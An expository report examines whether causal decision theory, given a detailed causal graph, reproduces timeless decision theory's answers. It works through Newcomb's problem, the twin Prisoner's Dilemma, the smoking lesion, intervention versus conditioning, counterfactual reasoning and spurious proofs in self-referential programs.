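# Does causal decision theory with an accurate causal graph act like timeless decision theory?

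## The question and the tools needed to state it

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what it believes and what it wants. Under most of its rules, the agent chooses the act with the highest expected utility. An act's expected utility is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability if the agent performs the act. Decision theories disagree about how to interpret that probability. Causal decision theory (CDT) interprets it causally, so only what an act would bring about counts in its favour. CDT's guiding idea, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, is that a good decision aims to produce good outcomes, not mere signs of them.

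Timeless decision theory (TDT) is a newer rival to causal decision theory (CDT). Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, developed it as an extension of CDT for problems in which somebody has predicted the agent's choice or a copy of the agent faces the same choice. CDT agents tend to end up with less than TDT agents in these problems. This is usually blamed on CDT's decision rule, but the fault may instead lie in the crude model of the situation that theorists give the CDT agent. If the model included how the predictor predicts, or why the copy acts as it does, the same rule might lead to TDT's answers without the agent having to modify itself. Readers of the web forum LessWrong debated this idea in 2012. The standard objection is that CDT cuts the agent's decision off from its causes in the model, so adding detail about those causes changes nothing.

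### Three test problems

The physicist William Newcomb devised the best known of these problems, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses a version in which an agent stands in front of two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor whose past forecasts were right 99% of the time has already predicted the agent's choice and left. She put the million in box B if and only if she expected the agent to leave box A behind. The agent can take box B alone ("one-boxing") or take both boxes ("two-boxing").

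| | She predicted one-boxing | She predicted two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take box B only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In each column two-boxing pays $1,000 more. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates this with a friend who can see inside the opaque box and will advise taking both boxes whatever she sees. Yet almost all one-boxers leave with a million dollars, and almost all two-boxers leave with a thousand. A CDT agent follows the friend's advice. Philosophers have argued for more than fifty years about whether that is rational, but their debate doesn't settle whether a CDT agent would still two-box if it had a better model of the predictor.

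The twin Prisoner's Dilemma replaces the predictor with a copy. Two players each choose, without communicating, to cooperate or to defect. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, give the players identical source code. Each player knows that the code will yield the same behaviour in both of them, but has no way to find out what that behaviour is except by deciding. Each ranks the outcomes in the usual order for a Prisoner's Dilemma, which the numbers 3, 2, 1 and 0 can encode:

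| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 |

Defecting earns one more point in either column, so a CDT agent defects. Its twin does the same, and each gets 1 point instead of the 2 they would have got by both cooperating. The philosopher David Lewis noted in 1979 that a Prisoner's Dilemma between psychological twins gives each player a Newcomb problem, with the twin's act in place of the prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares make the match exact with dollar payoffs: $1,000,000 each for mutual cooperation, $1,000 each for mutual defection, $1,001,000 for a lone defector and nothing for a lone cooperator.

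An agent could do well on these problems by treating every correlation between its act and the world as a reason to act. The smoking lesion problem is a counterexample to that policy. In its imaginary world, smoking does not cause lung cancer. Instead, an arterial lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer. Cancer develops in 99% of people with the lesion and 1% of people without it. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, smoking is worth the equivalent of $1,000 to the agent, and escaping death from cancer is worth $1,000,000. The agent cannot tell whether it has the lesion. Smokers die of cancer far more often than non-smokers, but quitting would not prevent any of these deaths, so a CDT agent smokes and gains the $1,000.

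Since smoking does cause cancer in the real world, Yudkowsky prefers a variant with chewing gum. In his invented figures, 90% of gum-chewers die of throat abscesses before age 50, against 10% of everyone else. A gene makes its carriers both chew gum and develop abscesses, but gum lowers the death rate from 99% to 89% among carriers and from 11% to 8% among non-carriers. He treats gum and cigarettes as variants of one problem, which he calls Solomon's Problem after an older example about King Solomon. The "causal answer" is to chew the gum, or to smoke in the cigarette version.

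### Causal graphs, conditioning and intervention

Talk of "a more accurate model" stays vague until there is some definite thing for the model to be. In this debate it is usually a causal graph: a diagram of variables, called nodes, joined by arrows that run from causes to effects, with no loops, and with a probability rule for each node given its direct causes. MacDermott and colleagues draw Newcomb's problem with four nodes. One stands for the agent's predisposition to one-box or two-box, one for the act, one for the prediction and one for the payoff. The arrows make two paths:

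predisposition → act → payoff

predisposition → prediction → payoff

The predisposition node accounts for the correlation between the act and the prediction, which match 99% of the time. A graph that left the two unconnected would get the statistics wrong. An arrow from the act to the prediction would get them right, which is enough for a purely statistical diagram (a Bayesian network). But in a causal graph every arrow must represent a direct causal influence, and the act cannot influence a prediction that was made before it. An arrow from the prediction to the act fails too, because changing the prediction would not change what the agent does. Making the predisposition a common cause of both fits the statistics and the causal relationships.

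The graph is also a recipe for probabilities. The probability of any complete state of affairs is a product with one factor for each node:

P(predisposition) × P(act | predisposition) × P(prediction | predisposition) × P(payoff | act, prediction)

The vertical bar means "given". Suppose half of all players are predisposed to one-box and half to two-box, players always act on their predisposition, and the predictor reads it correctly 99% of the time. Before anyone acts, box B is full with probability 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.5.

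Suppose we learn that a player took one box. The player must be predisposed to one-box, so the predictor probably foresaw the choice, and the probability that box B was full rises from 0.5 to 0.99. Updating on an observation in this way is called *conditioning*. Learning about one node can change the probability of any node correlated with it. This includes the node's causes, against the direction of the arrows, and those causes' other effects.

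An *intervention*, written do(act = one-box), instead sets the act node to a value, deletes the arrows into that node, and recomputes only what lies downstream. The factor P(act | predisposition) disappears from the product above, and the other factors don't change. The act is therefore no longer evidence about the predisposition. Half the players are still predisposed to one-box, and the probability that box B is full stays at 0.5.

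One can learn a conditional probability by observing players and recording what they did and what they won. Learning an interventional probability requires an experiment. According to MacDermott and colleagues, one would have to find players sufficiently similar to oneself, assign their acts at random, and make sure that the predictor could not have foreseen the assignment. In such a trial, the players assigned to one-box would find box B full no more often than the players assigned to two-box.

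*Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing* (Vassend 2022) applies the same surgery to a smoking case. The graph has an arrow from a gene to smoking, another from the gene to cancer, and none between smoking and cancer. Conditioning on smoking makes the gene more likely and so raises the probability of cancer. Intervening on smoking deletes the arrow from the gene to smoking, so the probability of cancer does not change. Vassend warns that do(A) marks a switch to a new probability distribution, the one that belongs to the cut graph. It is not a further proposition that the agent could learn to be true, as it might learn that it is raining.

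### The evidential and causal formulas

With both operations in hand, the two classic theories differ by a single symbol. Evidential decision theory (EDT) tells an agent to choose the act with the highest expected utility conditional on the news that it performs the act:

EU(act) = Σ U(outcome) · P(outcome | act)

CDT puts the intervention in place of the news:

EU(act) = Σ U(outcome) · P(outcome | do(act))

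Here U is the utility of an outcome, and the sum runs over all the outcomes the act might have. For Newcomb's problem, with a dollar counting as one unit of utility, the EDT values are:

one-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

An EDT agent one-boxes, because one-boxing has a much higher expected value. (Yudkowsky and Soares at one point give the first figure as $999,000, which is a slip; their later calculation for the same odds has $990,000.) The predictor only needs to be slightly more accurate than a coin flip. If she is right with the same probability whichever act the agent performs, the two acts have equal expected value at an accuracy of 50.05%, and one-boxing has the higher expected value at any accuracy above that.

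An exact twin is an even simpler case. Conditional on cooperating, the agent can be sure that its twin cooperates too, which is worth 2. Conditional on defecting, it can be sure that its twin defects too, which is worth 1. An EDT agent therefore cooperates.

EDT's formula does well in those two problems but gives the wrong answer in the smoking problem. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* has a toy version in which smoking without cancer is worth 1, abstaining without cancer 0, smoking with cancer −9 and abstaining with cancer −10. Smoking is therefore worth one point more whether or not the agent gets cancer. Suppose the probability of cancer is 0.8 given smoking and 0.2 given abstaining, purely because of the common cause. Then EDT values smoking at 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7 and abstaining at 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 0 = −2, so the agent gives up a harmless pleasure to avoid bad news. Under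 an intervention, the probability of cancer is the same number c for both acts, so smoking is worth 1 − 10c and abstaining −10c, which makes smoking better by one point for every value of c.

Both theories come in several versions. The philosopher Ellery Eells argued that an agent who notices its own craving for a cigarette already has the relevant evidence, so smoking adds no bad news. An EDT agent who reasons this way smokes, but Yudkowsky and Soares observe that it also two-boxes. Older, non-graphical versions of CDT use the probabilities of conditionals ("if I were to take one box, the million would be there") or average over hypotheses about what depends causally on what. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the versions of CDT make equivalent recommendations in cases that meet their background assumptions, although Vassend notes that the computer scientist Judea Pearl,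 whose do-notation the graphical version uses, has been less sure that they are equivalent. This report uses the graphical version because the claim it examines is about graphs. "Standard CDT" will mean the do-formula applied to the agent's bodily act in a graph of ordinary physical causes.

### What acting like TDT would take

Under TDT, an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of the computation it is running, wherever anything runs or predicts that computation. A TDT agent therefore one-boxes in Newcomb's problem, cooperates with an exact twin, and smokes in the smoking lesion problem, as a causal decision theory agent would.

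| | Newcomb's problem | Exact twin | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | one box | cooperate | abstain |
| Standard CDT | both boxes | defect | smoke |
| TDT | one box | cooperate | smoke |

To reproduce TDT's behaviour, an agent must at least match the bottom row in all three columns, though it could do so and still act differently from TDT in some other problem. One-boxing alone is not enough, since an EDT agent also one-boxes. The agent must also use the same decision rule and the same way of drawing graphs in all three problems. A modeller who adds an arrow from the act to the prediction because one-boxing looks attractive, and omits the arrow from smoking to the lesion because smoking looks attractive, has chosen the graphs to give the desired answers. The agent's reasons can differ from a TDT agent's, since different calculations can lead to the same acts.

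"Without self-modification" restricts timing as well as method. Suppose an agent learns about Newcomb's problem before the predictor has examined it, and can bind itself irrevocably to one-boxing. Yudkowsky points out that under every decision theory, including CDT, it should do so, because a resolution made at that stage causes the predictor to fill the box. (The same agent has no reason to bind itself against chewing gum, since no resolution can remove a gene.) An agent that replaces its whole decision procedure in advance is doing something similar on a larger scale. The claim that CDT agents with enough warning would turn themselves into something like TDT agents is therefore far less open to dispute. The contested claim concerns an agent that made no such preparations. The predictor has already filled box B or left it empty, and only then does the agent apply the do-formula, using the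 decision procedure it has always had.

### The claim as an argument

In premises, the case for the claim looks like this:

1. CDT applies the do-formula to the most accurate causal graph available.
2. An accurate graph makes the prediction, and the twin's act, depend on the agent's deciding process.
3. The agent's choice is an intervention on that process.

Therefore, a CDT agent with an accurate graph acts like a TDT agent.

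If the premises are true, the conclusion follows for the three tests. If the predisposition node in the four-node graph stands for the deciding process, setting it to "one-boxer" makes the box 99% likely to be full, because the prediction is now downstream of the intervention. The expected payoff is $990,000, compared with $11,000 for setting the node to "two-boxer". EDT gives the same figures, but here the agent reasons only from causes to effects. With an exact twin, setting the shared process to "cooperate" is worth 2 and setting it to "defect" is worth 1. The lesion differs because it is upstream, among the causes of the smoker's deciding process. Intervening on that process deletes the arrow from the lesion and leaves the risk of cancer unchanged, so the agent smokes. One rule produces all three of TDT's answers, which is a good part of the claim's appeal.

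Nearly everyone accepts premise 1, about the most accurate graph, if "accurate" means accurate about physical causes. Disagreement starts when the graph is supposed to include more than physical causes. MacDermott and colleagues show that the twin problem can be read in two ways. If intervening on the agent's behaviour means changing the physical result of compiling the code on one machine, the twin's machine is unaffected, and the two players are connected only through a common cause. If it means changing how that source code compiles in all cases, the twin changes as well. They call the second kind of graph "logical-causal" and say that Pearl's notion of causality is the physical one. A defender of standard CDT can accept premise 1 for physical graphs and still deny that a theory that uses logical-causal graphs should be called CDT.

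Descriptions of CDT differ on how it handles premise 2, that the prediction and the twin's act depend on the deciding process. The 2012 LessWrong primer *Decision Theories* distinguishes a CDT agent by its assumption that its decision is independent of everyone else's simultaneous decisions. On that description, the agent has a false belief about its twin, and correcting the belief ought to help. A commenter on the primer objected that the theories differ in how they interpret the likelihood of a consequence given an act, whether or not other agents are present. Yudkowsky and Soares's treatment fits the objection better. They give their CDT agent a graph in which a predisposition causes both the act and the prediction, which is a physical form of premise 2, and the agent still two-boxes. The difference matters because a better graph might fix a fault in the agent's beliefs but might not fix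 one in the operation the agent performs on the graph.

The remaining premise, premise 3, is that the choice is an intervention on the deciding process, and it meets the strongest opposition. Standard causal theorists reject it because they place the intervention on the act. In the graph for a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), for example, intervening on the left player's act leaves the right player's act unchanged. Yudkowsky, who invented TDT, agrees that CDT intervenes on the act. In 2017 he and Soares presented functional decision theory (FDT), the successor to TDT, and on their account it differs from CDT precisely in where the agent intervenes. A CDT agent intervenes on a variable for what its body does, while an FDT agent intervenes on a variable for what its decision function outputs. They would therefore say that an agent that intervenes on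 its deciding process is no longer following CDT.

Supporters of the claim answer that the do-formula doesn't specify which node is the agent's choice. They say that a deliberating agent is a process, and that its deliberation determines the outcome of that process, which then causes the hand to move towards the box. MacDermott and colleagues give them some support by proposing to treat FDT as a version of CDT with two changes: it selects a decision rule instead of an act, and it uses logical instead of physical causality. Whether an agent that makes one or both changes is still following CDT depends on what "act" was supposed to mean in CDT.

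## Why causal decision theory takes both boxes even with a detailed graph

When an agent using standard CDT applies the do-formula, it intervenes on the bodily act. In *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory*, Soares describes this intervention as replacing the action node's rule with a constant function, which ignores its inputs and always returns the same value. The node then no longer depends on anything upstream, however much upstream detail the graph includes.

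### Newcomb's problem step by step

To evaluate one-boxing in the four-node graph, the agent deletes the arrow from the predisposition to the act and sets the act to "one-box". The probability that box B is full is then

P(full | do(act)) = Σ P(predisposition) · P(full | predisposition)

where the sum runs over the two predispositions. The act does not appear on the right-hand side, so the result is one number, p, for both acts. Conditioning would have given

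P(full | act) = Σ P(predisposition | act) · P(full | predisposition)

which differs only in its first factor. The CDT values follow directly:

one-boxing: p × $1,000,000

two-boxing: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

| Probability p of a full box | Value of one-boxing | Value of two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | $10,000 | $11,000 |
| 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 0.99 | $990,000 | $991,000 |

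A CDT agent that knows itself well will be in the top row. It expects to two-box, infers that the predictor foresaw this, and puts p at about 0.01. This self-knowledge lowers its expected winnings to about $11,000, the same amount an EDT agent would expect from two-boxing. But while an EDT agent would expect $990,000 from one-boxing, the CDT agent expects only $10,000, so it still ranks two-boxing higher.

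CDT also recommends two-boxing when it is formulated without causal graphs. In *Philosophical Papers Volume II*, Lewis uses "dependency hypotheses", which are complete hypotheses about how the things an agent cares about do or don't depend causally on what it does now. In Newcomb's problem, the two that matter are that the million is there whatever the agent does and that it is missing whatever the agent does. The agent weights each hypothesis by its present credence in it, and two-boxing pays $1,000 more under both.

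### Adding detail upstream

A more detailed graph gives the same ranking, even if it has billions of nodes, as long as no chain of arrows leads from the act to the prediction. If a single predisposition node is too crude, a modeller could replace it with the agent's genes and upbringing, the state of every neuron at the time of the prediction, and the train of thought that followed. She could also add the predictor's brain scanner and the full physical simulation that the predictor ran on the scan results.

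After do(act = a), the probability of a complete state of affairs is the product of every node's factor except the act's own. We can find the probability of a full box by summing out the effects of the act, starting with those furthest downstream. Each factor is a probability distribution over its own node, so it sums to 1 and drops out. The remaining factors belong to nodes that are not effects of the act, so a does not appear in any of them. The probability of a full box is therefore the same for every act, and it equals the probability the agent had before intervening.

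The agent still takes both boxes if it reads its own brain scan before choosing. The scan may move p close to 0 or 1, but the agent then uses the new p to evaluate both acts.

Causal decision theory takes both boxes even if the upstream state completely determines the act. Suppose the agent is a deterministic program and the predictor has run an exact copy of it. Given the program, one act has probability 1 and the other has probability 0. As Soares and Fallenstein point out in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, probabilities conditional on an event of probability zero are undefined. An EDT agent with perfect knowledge of its own program therefore could not evaluate the act it was not going to perform. A CDT agent can, because the intervention deletes the rule that gave that act probability 0, but this deletion also makes the agent two-box.

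Causal theorists considered very detailed models early on. Lewis imagined Newcomb's predictor as able to detect "the entire vast combination of causal factors" that would lead someone to leave the thousand behind. In his general description of such problems, an agent can take or leave a small good, and some prior state makes both taking the good and suffering a great evil more likely. The agent controls neither the prior state nor the evil. If the good is worth g and the evil is a loss of e, EDT recommends declining the good whenever taking it raises the probability of the evil by more than g/e. In Newcomb's problem, the evil is missing out on the million, the threshold is 0.001, and taking the thousand raises the probability of the evil by 0.98.

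Lewis would take the good anyway. If the prior state obtains, the agent cannot change it now, and declining the good only shields the agent from the bad news. Lewis compares declining to the behaviour of an ostrich. His argument requires the prior state to be outside the agent's control, and it holds however much the agent knows about that state.

### The same derivation for a twin

The limiting case of a detailed model of the agent is a twin that copies everything relevant. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, treats simulation as the best example of a predictive process. The predictor builds a replica of the agent, puts it in a replica of the agent's predicament, and watches what it does. The replica could be an atom-for-atom duplicate, a pattern of bits in a computer or beads on an abacus. It could even choose after the agent does, as long as the agent's choice has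 no influence on it. Lewis thinks it is rational to defect in the Prisoners' Dilemma no matter how alike the two prisoners are, or how certain they are that they will decide alike.

In the graph for this case, the shared source code has one arrow to the agent's act and another to the twin's act. Intervening on the agent's act deletes only the first arrow. If p is the probability that the twin cooperates, the values are:

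cooperating: 2p + 0 × (1 − p) = 2p

defecting: 3p + 1 × (1 − p) = 2p + 1

Defecting is worth one point more than cooperating, whatever the value of p. A line-by-line trace of the source code would be upstream of both acts, so it could change p but not the one-point difference. Soares and Fallenstein give this derivation but reject its conclusion. They count Allan Gibbard, William Harper, Lewis and James Joyce among the philosophers who think it rational to defect against a perfect copy.

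We can restate the point in terms of programs instead of graphs. A CDT agent assigns probabilities to the outputs of every computation except its own, and returns the output with the highest expected utility given those probabilities. The twin's computation runs elsewhere, so the agent counts it among the others even though the code is identical. The agent can't find out what the twin will do by simulating it in full, since the twin would be running the same simulation. (Some writers think this kind of self-reference is the reason for cutting the agent's decision off from its causes.) But even if someone trustworthy told the agent what the twin would do, it would defect either way.

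The cut graph exactly describes a situation in which a technician can alter one of the two machines after the copying and before either of them acts. If the technician makes that machine defect, it gains a point and the other machine's action doesn't change. Soares and Fallenstein agree with CDT about what the technician should do, but not about whether a machine choosing for itself should reason as if it were the technician, altering one copy while the other stays fixed.

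### The single action node

Every graph so far has had one node for the agent's action, which the do-formula requires. Soares and Fallenstein call CDT underspecified because it isn't obvious how to construct such a graph. A sufficiently accurate description of a computer would be about transistors, and one of a person would be about neurons or subatomic particles. Neither description has "the agent's action" as a basic ingredient. A modeller has to choose which part of the description to label as the action, which becomes hard if, for example, the agent has distributed itself across several machines.

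The modeller could ignore the parts and treat the action as a unit. Soares and Fallenstein accept this as a practical shortcut but doubt that it always identifies the best action. In their example, an agent might overheat, and some of its actions take more computation than others. A model that leaves out the individual transistors may also leave out the heat they give off. They think a graph could probably capture problems like this, but that it isn't yet obvious how.

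The finest-grained graph may have no node for the do-formula to work on, which is a problem for the premise that CDT uses the most accurate graph available. But this gives little support to the claim that CDT would then act like TDT. The modeller could draw the boundary of the action around the moving hand, the last nerve signal or a processor's output register, and the agent would still two-box, because the predictor relied on something earlier. This changes only if the boundary includes something the prediction depends on, such as an intention or a policy, or if the graph makes the prediction an effect of the choice. A better physical description of neurons and transistors does not by itself require the modeller to do either.

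### Is the cut graph inaccurate?

A critic can object that the graph the agent uses to decide is inaccurate. In the problem, the predictor is right 99% of the time. In the cut graph, she is right with probability p if the agent one-boxes and 1 − p if it two-boxes, where p is the probability that she predicted one-boxing. These average 0.5 whatever p is, so the agent starts with a correct model of the predictor but decides using one in which she does no better than a coin flip.

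With a perfect predictor, the argument for taking both boxes relies on outcomes that never happen. If the predictor foresaw one-boxing, taking both boxes would yield $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. If the predictor foresaw two-boxing, it would yield $1,000 instead of $0. But nobody ever gets the $1,001,000 or the $0, because both require the predictor to be wrong. The only possible outcomes are $1,000,000 for taking one box and $1,000 for taking both.

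Soares and Fallenstein make the same complaint about the prisoner's dilemma against a twin, where the cut graph allows one player to cooperate while the other defects. Two runs of the same deterministic program on the same input must give the same output, even though neither run affects the other. An intervention on one player's act ignores this logical connection. In Soares's version of the game, where the players trade tokens, overwriting one player's decision likewise ignores that the two decisions must be equal.

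A causal theorist can accept all of this arithmetic and still reject the objection. The uncut graph is the agent's description of the actual world, where the predictor is 99% accurate. The cut graph represents a supposition contrary to fact, which has to depart from the facts somewhere. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper 2020) shows that this applies to decision theories generally. Let f be the agent's deterministic decision procedure and x its situation, and suppose that f(x) = b. To evaluate another act, c, the agent has to ask what would happen if f(x) = c, which is physically and logically impossible. Topper describes each decision theory as a way of building a hypothetical world around this question, with EDT making large changes to the agent's model of the actual world, CDT making minimal ones, and FDT somewhere in between. TDT also has agents suppose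 that a computation returns something it does not return, so its supporters can't fault CDT merely for considering impossible situations. They have to show that CDT holds the wrong things fixed.

CDT holds the past fixed, which raises a difficulty if the world is deterministic. Wolfgang Schwarz, who thinks two-boxing is clearly right, points out in *Why would you do that?* (2019) that any world in which you act differently would then have either different laws of nature or a different distant past. He thinks every way of choosing between these causes problems. Lewis argued that if he had raised his hand, the distant past would have been the same and some actual law would have failed to hold, though he denied that this gave him the power to break laws. In Newcomb's problem, this means that if the agent had acted differently, its brain would still have been in the same state when the predictor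 examined it, and events would have diverged only later. Deleting the arrow into the act in the causal graph has the same effect.

The alternative is what Lewis (1979) calls back-tracking, which is arguing that if the present were different, its past causes would have had to be different too. Ordinary English allows both kinds of reasoning. In *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking*, Gallow imagines two people somewhere high up. One tells the other, "If you jumped, you would die." The other replies that he has no death wish, so if he jumped, there would be a safety net and he would live. Neither seems to have said anything false, because the first speaker holds fixed the missing net and the second holds fixed his wish to live.

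"If I took one box, the predictor would have foreseen it" sounds true when we reason like the second speaker. But Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, an early statement of CDT, hold that either this conditional or its counterpart for taking both boxes is false, even if the predictor is infallible. The false one is about the act the agent will not perform. *Two-boxing is irrational* calls this dubious as a claim about English, but allows that Gibbard and Harper can stipulate how they want their conditionals read. But Dorst, in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory*, thinks they must either accept a theory much closer to EDT than it first appears or stop explaining CDT in terms of counterfactuals.

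An example about Lewis's cat, Bruce, shows the point of the stipulation. Suppose Lewis is convinced that stroking Bruce has no influence on whether Bruce purrs. He also believes that he would only stroke Bruce when in a certain mood, and that this mood makes Bruce purr by emotional telepathy. On a back-tracking reading, "If Lewis stroked Bruce, Bruce would purr" is true, but stroking Bruce to make him purr would be pointless. The smoking lesion works the same way. "If I gave up smoking, I would turn out not to have the lesion" is a back-tracking conditional, and an agent who relied on it would gain nothing by giving up smoking.

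Restoring every correlation to the cut graph gives EDT's answers, which fail the smoking test. Soares and Fallenstein want to restore only the logical connections. That is more promising, but it requires a graph that represents computations as well as physical causes, and they concede that no fully satisfactory theory of the required counterfactuals exists yet.

Holding the past fixed can also look bad in cases without a predictor. The philosopher Arif Ahmed, in *Causal Decision Theory is false*, has a character called Suzie choose between two bets on a proposition P:

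| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | wins $10 | loses $1 |
| Bet 2 | wins $1 | loses $10 |

P is the proposition that the past state of the world was such as to cause Suzie to take Bet 2. If she takes Bet 2, P is true and she wins $1. If she takes Bet 1, P is false and she loses $1. But she can't affect the past, so under CDT she uses the same probability q for P whichever bet she is considering. Bet 1 is then worth 11q − 1 dollars and Bet 2 is worth 11q − 10. Bet 1 is worth $9 more for every q, so she takes it, even though she is certain to lose. Ahmed regards this as a refutation of CDT. Fusco (2023), defending CDT against a related challenge from the philosopher Adam Elga, emphasises that laws of nature have the status of predictors. If that comparison is right, Suzie faces something like Newcomb's problem with nature as the predictor, and her loss gives committed two-boxers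 little reason to change their minds beyond what Newcomb's problem had already given them.

Two-boxers have long answered the complaint that they end up poor by saying they never had a choice about the million, because it was already missing when they chose. As Lewis put it in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), "the riches were reserved for the irrational." He hoped to show that a predictor could reward irrationality by any standard, including the one-boxer's, so he imagined one who leaves the million only for people who defy EDT. But the story contradicts itself, because once the agent knows which act the predictor rewards, EDT recommends that act. Lewis concluded that the argument about riches ends in a standoff, with each side able to hold its position consistently.

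Holding the past fixed still leaves open why the agent would act differently. Suppose you have every reason to do one thing, and you consider what would happen if you did the other. In *Why would you do that?*, Schwarz considers two explanations of why you would do it and objects to both. The first is that you would have had different beliefs and desires. But then someone who is afraid of heights could conclude that he ought to walk to the cliff edge, since he isn't afraid in the situations where he goes there. The second is that you would have kept your beliefs and desires but acted against them because of a glitch in your brain. In that case you would presumably turn back from the cliff at once, puzzled, and seek medical advice, which isn't what people mean to evaluate when they decide whether to visit a cliff.

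Deleting the arrow from predisposition to act amounts to supposing that a glitch, rather than the agent's predisposition, produces the act. This is fairly harmless in Newcomb's problem because the payoff depends only on which boxes the agent takes and what is in them, so the agent still takes both. Supposing that the agent had different motives could change the answer, but only if the agent already had them when the predictor made her prediction. The agent would then be back-tracking, which means supposing a different past as well as a different act.

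## Can an agent include its own output in its model?

According to premise 2, the prediction and the twin's act both depend on the agent's deciding process in an accurate graph. So far, a modeller has drawn that process from the outside. But the agent also has to use the graph, and when it does, it is running the process the graph describes. A complete graph would already contain the answer the agent is still working out. This causes trouble for programs and, some philosophers think, for people. It may also justify CDT's cut for reasons unrelated to holding the past fixed.

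### A program that reasons about its own output

The LessWrong writer orthonormal followed the primer *Decision Theories* with a more technical series about a tournament of computer programs. In the simplest game, a single program, X, gets $1 if it outputs a and $10 if it outputs b. X can read the game's source code and its own, and it has a theorem prover that never proves anything false. For each possible output, X searches for a proof that producing it implies a particular payoff. If X finds a proof for every output, it produces the one with the highest proved payoff. Otherwise, it uses a default strategy. orthonormal calls this rule "naive decision theory".

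We would like X to prove "if X outputs a, the payoff is $1" and "if X outputs b, the payoff is $10", and then to output b. But X could also do this:

1. Prove "X outputs a".
2. Prove "if X outputs a, the payoff is $1".
3. Prove "if X outputs b, the payoff is $0".
4. Output a.

The third line is logically true, even though it looks like a mistake. In logic, "if P then Q" is false only when P is true and Q is false. X outputs a, so "X outputs b" is false, and every conditional that starts with it is true, whether it ends with $0 or a million dollars. X compares $1 with $0 and outputs a, which makes the first line true as well. X has lost $9 without making a logical error. The third line is what orthonormal calls a spurious counterfactual. X can prove such statements only about outputs it doesn't produce, so the payoff it receives never reveals the problem.

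Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, allows X to prove what it will output before it has chosen. The theorem says that if a reasonably strong formal system can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true", then it can also prove S. Let S be "if X outputs b, the payoff is $0", and suppose X looks for a proof of S before it looks for any other statement about b. If S had a proof, X would find it and output a, and S would then be true because X does not output b. X's system can formalize this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem it can prove S. X therefore finds a proof of S and outputs a.

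A commenter on the post doubted that this would happen to a program nobody had sabotaged, since the genuine proofs should be shorter and X should find them first. He changed his mind after learning that a contrived proof could make X check it out of order. The user cousin_it showed how to write a valid but malicious theorem prover that finds a spurious proof and acts on it. Another user, gRR, showed that malicious code in the game could fool an agent with a good prover. Both constructions require someone to deliberately cause the failure, so they are better evidence that naive decision theory can be exploited than that it would often fail by accident.

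Forbidding X from proving any statement of the form "X outputs a" doesn't solve the problem, because X can prove the same thing in another form. Gödel showed how to encode statements about formal systems as statements about whole numbers, so a theorem about an ordinary-looking equation may amount, under a suitable code, to a theorem about X's output. The spurious conditionals would then follow without X recognising that it had reasoned about itself. No list of banned statements would be complete, because X provably cannot recognise every possible encoding of its own prover.

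orthonormal also considers having X prove only what the other player will do, and then look up the payoffs in a table. X would have to take the table on trust, because deducing the payoffs from the game's code would bring the problem back. It could also still find a spurious conditional about the predictor in Newcomb's problem and two-box, or find one about its own copy and defect.

A commenter on *Decision Theories* described a stranger repair called "playing chicken with the inconsistency". If X ever proves that it won't produce some output, it must immediately produce that output. In the one-player game, X can prove from the code that b pays $10. If it also proved that b pays $0, it could conclude that it won't output b, and the new rule would make it output b. X would then have proved something false, which a sound theorem prover never does, so X never finds the spurious proof. With this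 rule X can safely reason about its own output, so a program doesn't strictly need CDT's cut.

CDT's own solution is to substitute each possible output into the game's code. X writes a where its output belongs and calculates a payoff of $1, then writes b there and calculates a payoff of $10. X is evaluating a function at two points, so the results don't depend on which output it eventually produces. X uses no conditionals, so none can have a false first half. This is the do-formula again, with X's output node set to a constant.

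When X asks about b, it supposes something that its own code makes logically impossible. Soares and Fallenstein call such suppositions counterpossibles and discuss two attempts to handle them, one using graphical models and the other using proof search. Substitution is close to the graphical approach, and the chicken rule is close to the proof-search approach.

X must still decide how many places to substitute its output into. Newcomb's predictor also has X's source code, and her program computes what X will do. If X substitutes "one-box" only where its own move enters the game, it treats her as if she were predicting an unrelated program, and it two-boxes. If it also substitutes "one-box" where her program computes X's output, she fills box B. orthonormal develops TDT from the second kind of substitution. So the danger of spurious proofs is a good reason for an agent to treat its output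 as something it sets rather than deduces, but CDT and TDT both do that.

### Can a deliberating person predict herself?

Philosophers have argued about a similar problem since the 1970s. Wolfgang Spohn in 1977, and later Isaac Levi, held that someone deciding what to do should not assign her present options any credences (degrees of belief from 0, certainly false, to 1, certainly true). She can have credences about what she will do next week or what somebody else is about to do. Levi's slogan for the thesis is "deliberation crowds out prediction".

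Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, argues for it with bets. Suppose a customer prefers tea to coffee, and a friend offers to sell her a ticket that pays $10 if she orders tea. At any price below $10, her best plan is to buy the ticket and order tea, so her fair price for the ticket is $10. If credences are fair betting rates, she must be certain that she will order tea. But Levi also thinks that something is an option only if the agent considers it a serious possibility. She no longer considers ordering coffee a serious possibility, so tea is her only option and she has nothing to decide. The same reasoning applies to every choice, so principles of rational choice would never rule out an available option.

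Levi's view allows an agent to have credences in her own options without incoherence, provided they don't determine her betting rates. But such credences would be "a useless epiphenomenon", since the purpose of a credence in deliberation is to help calculate expected values.

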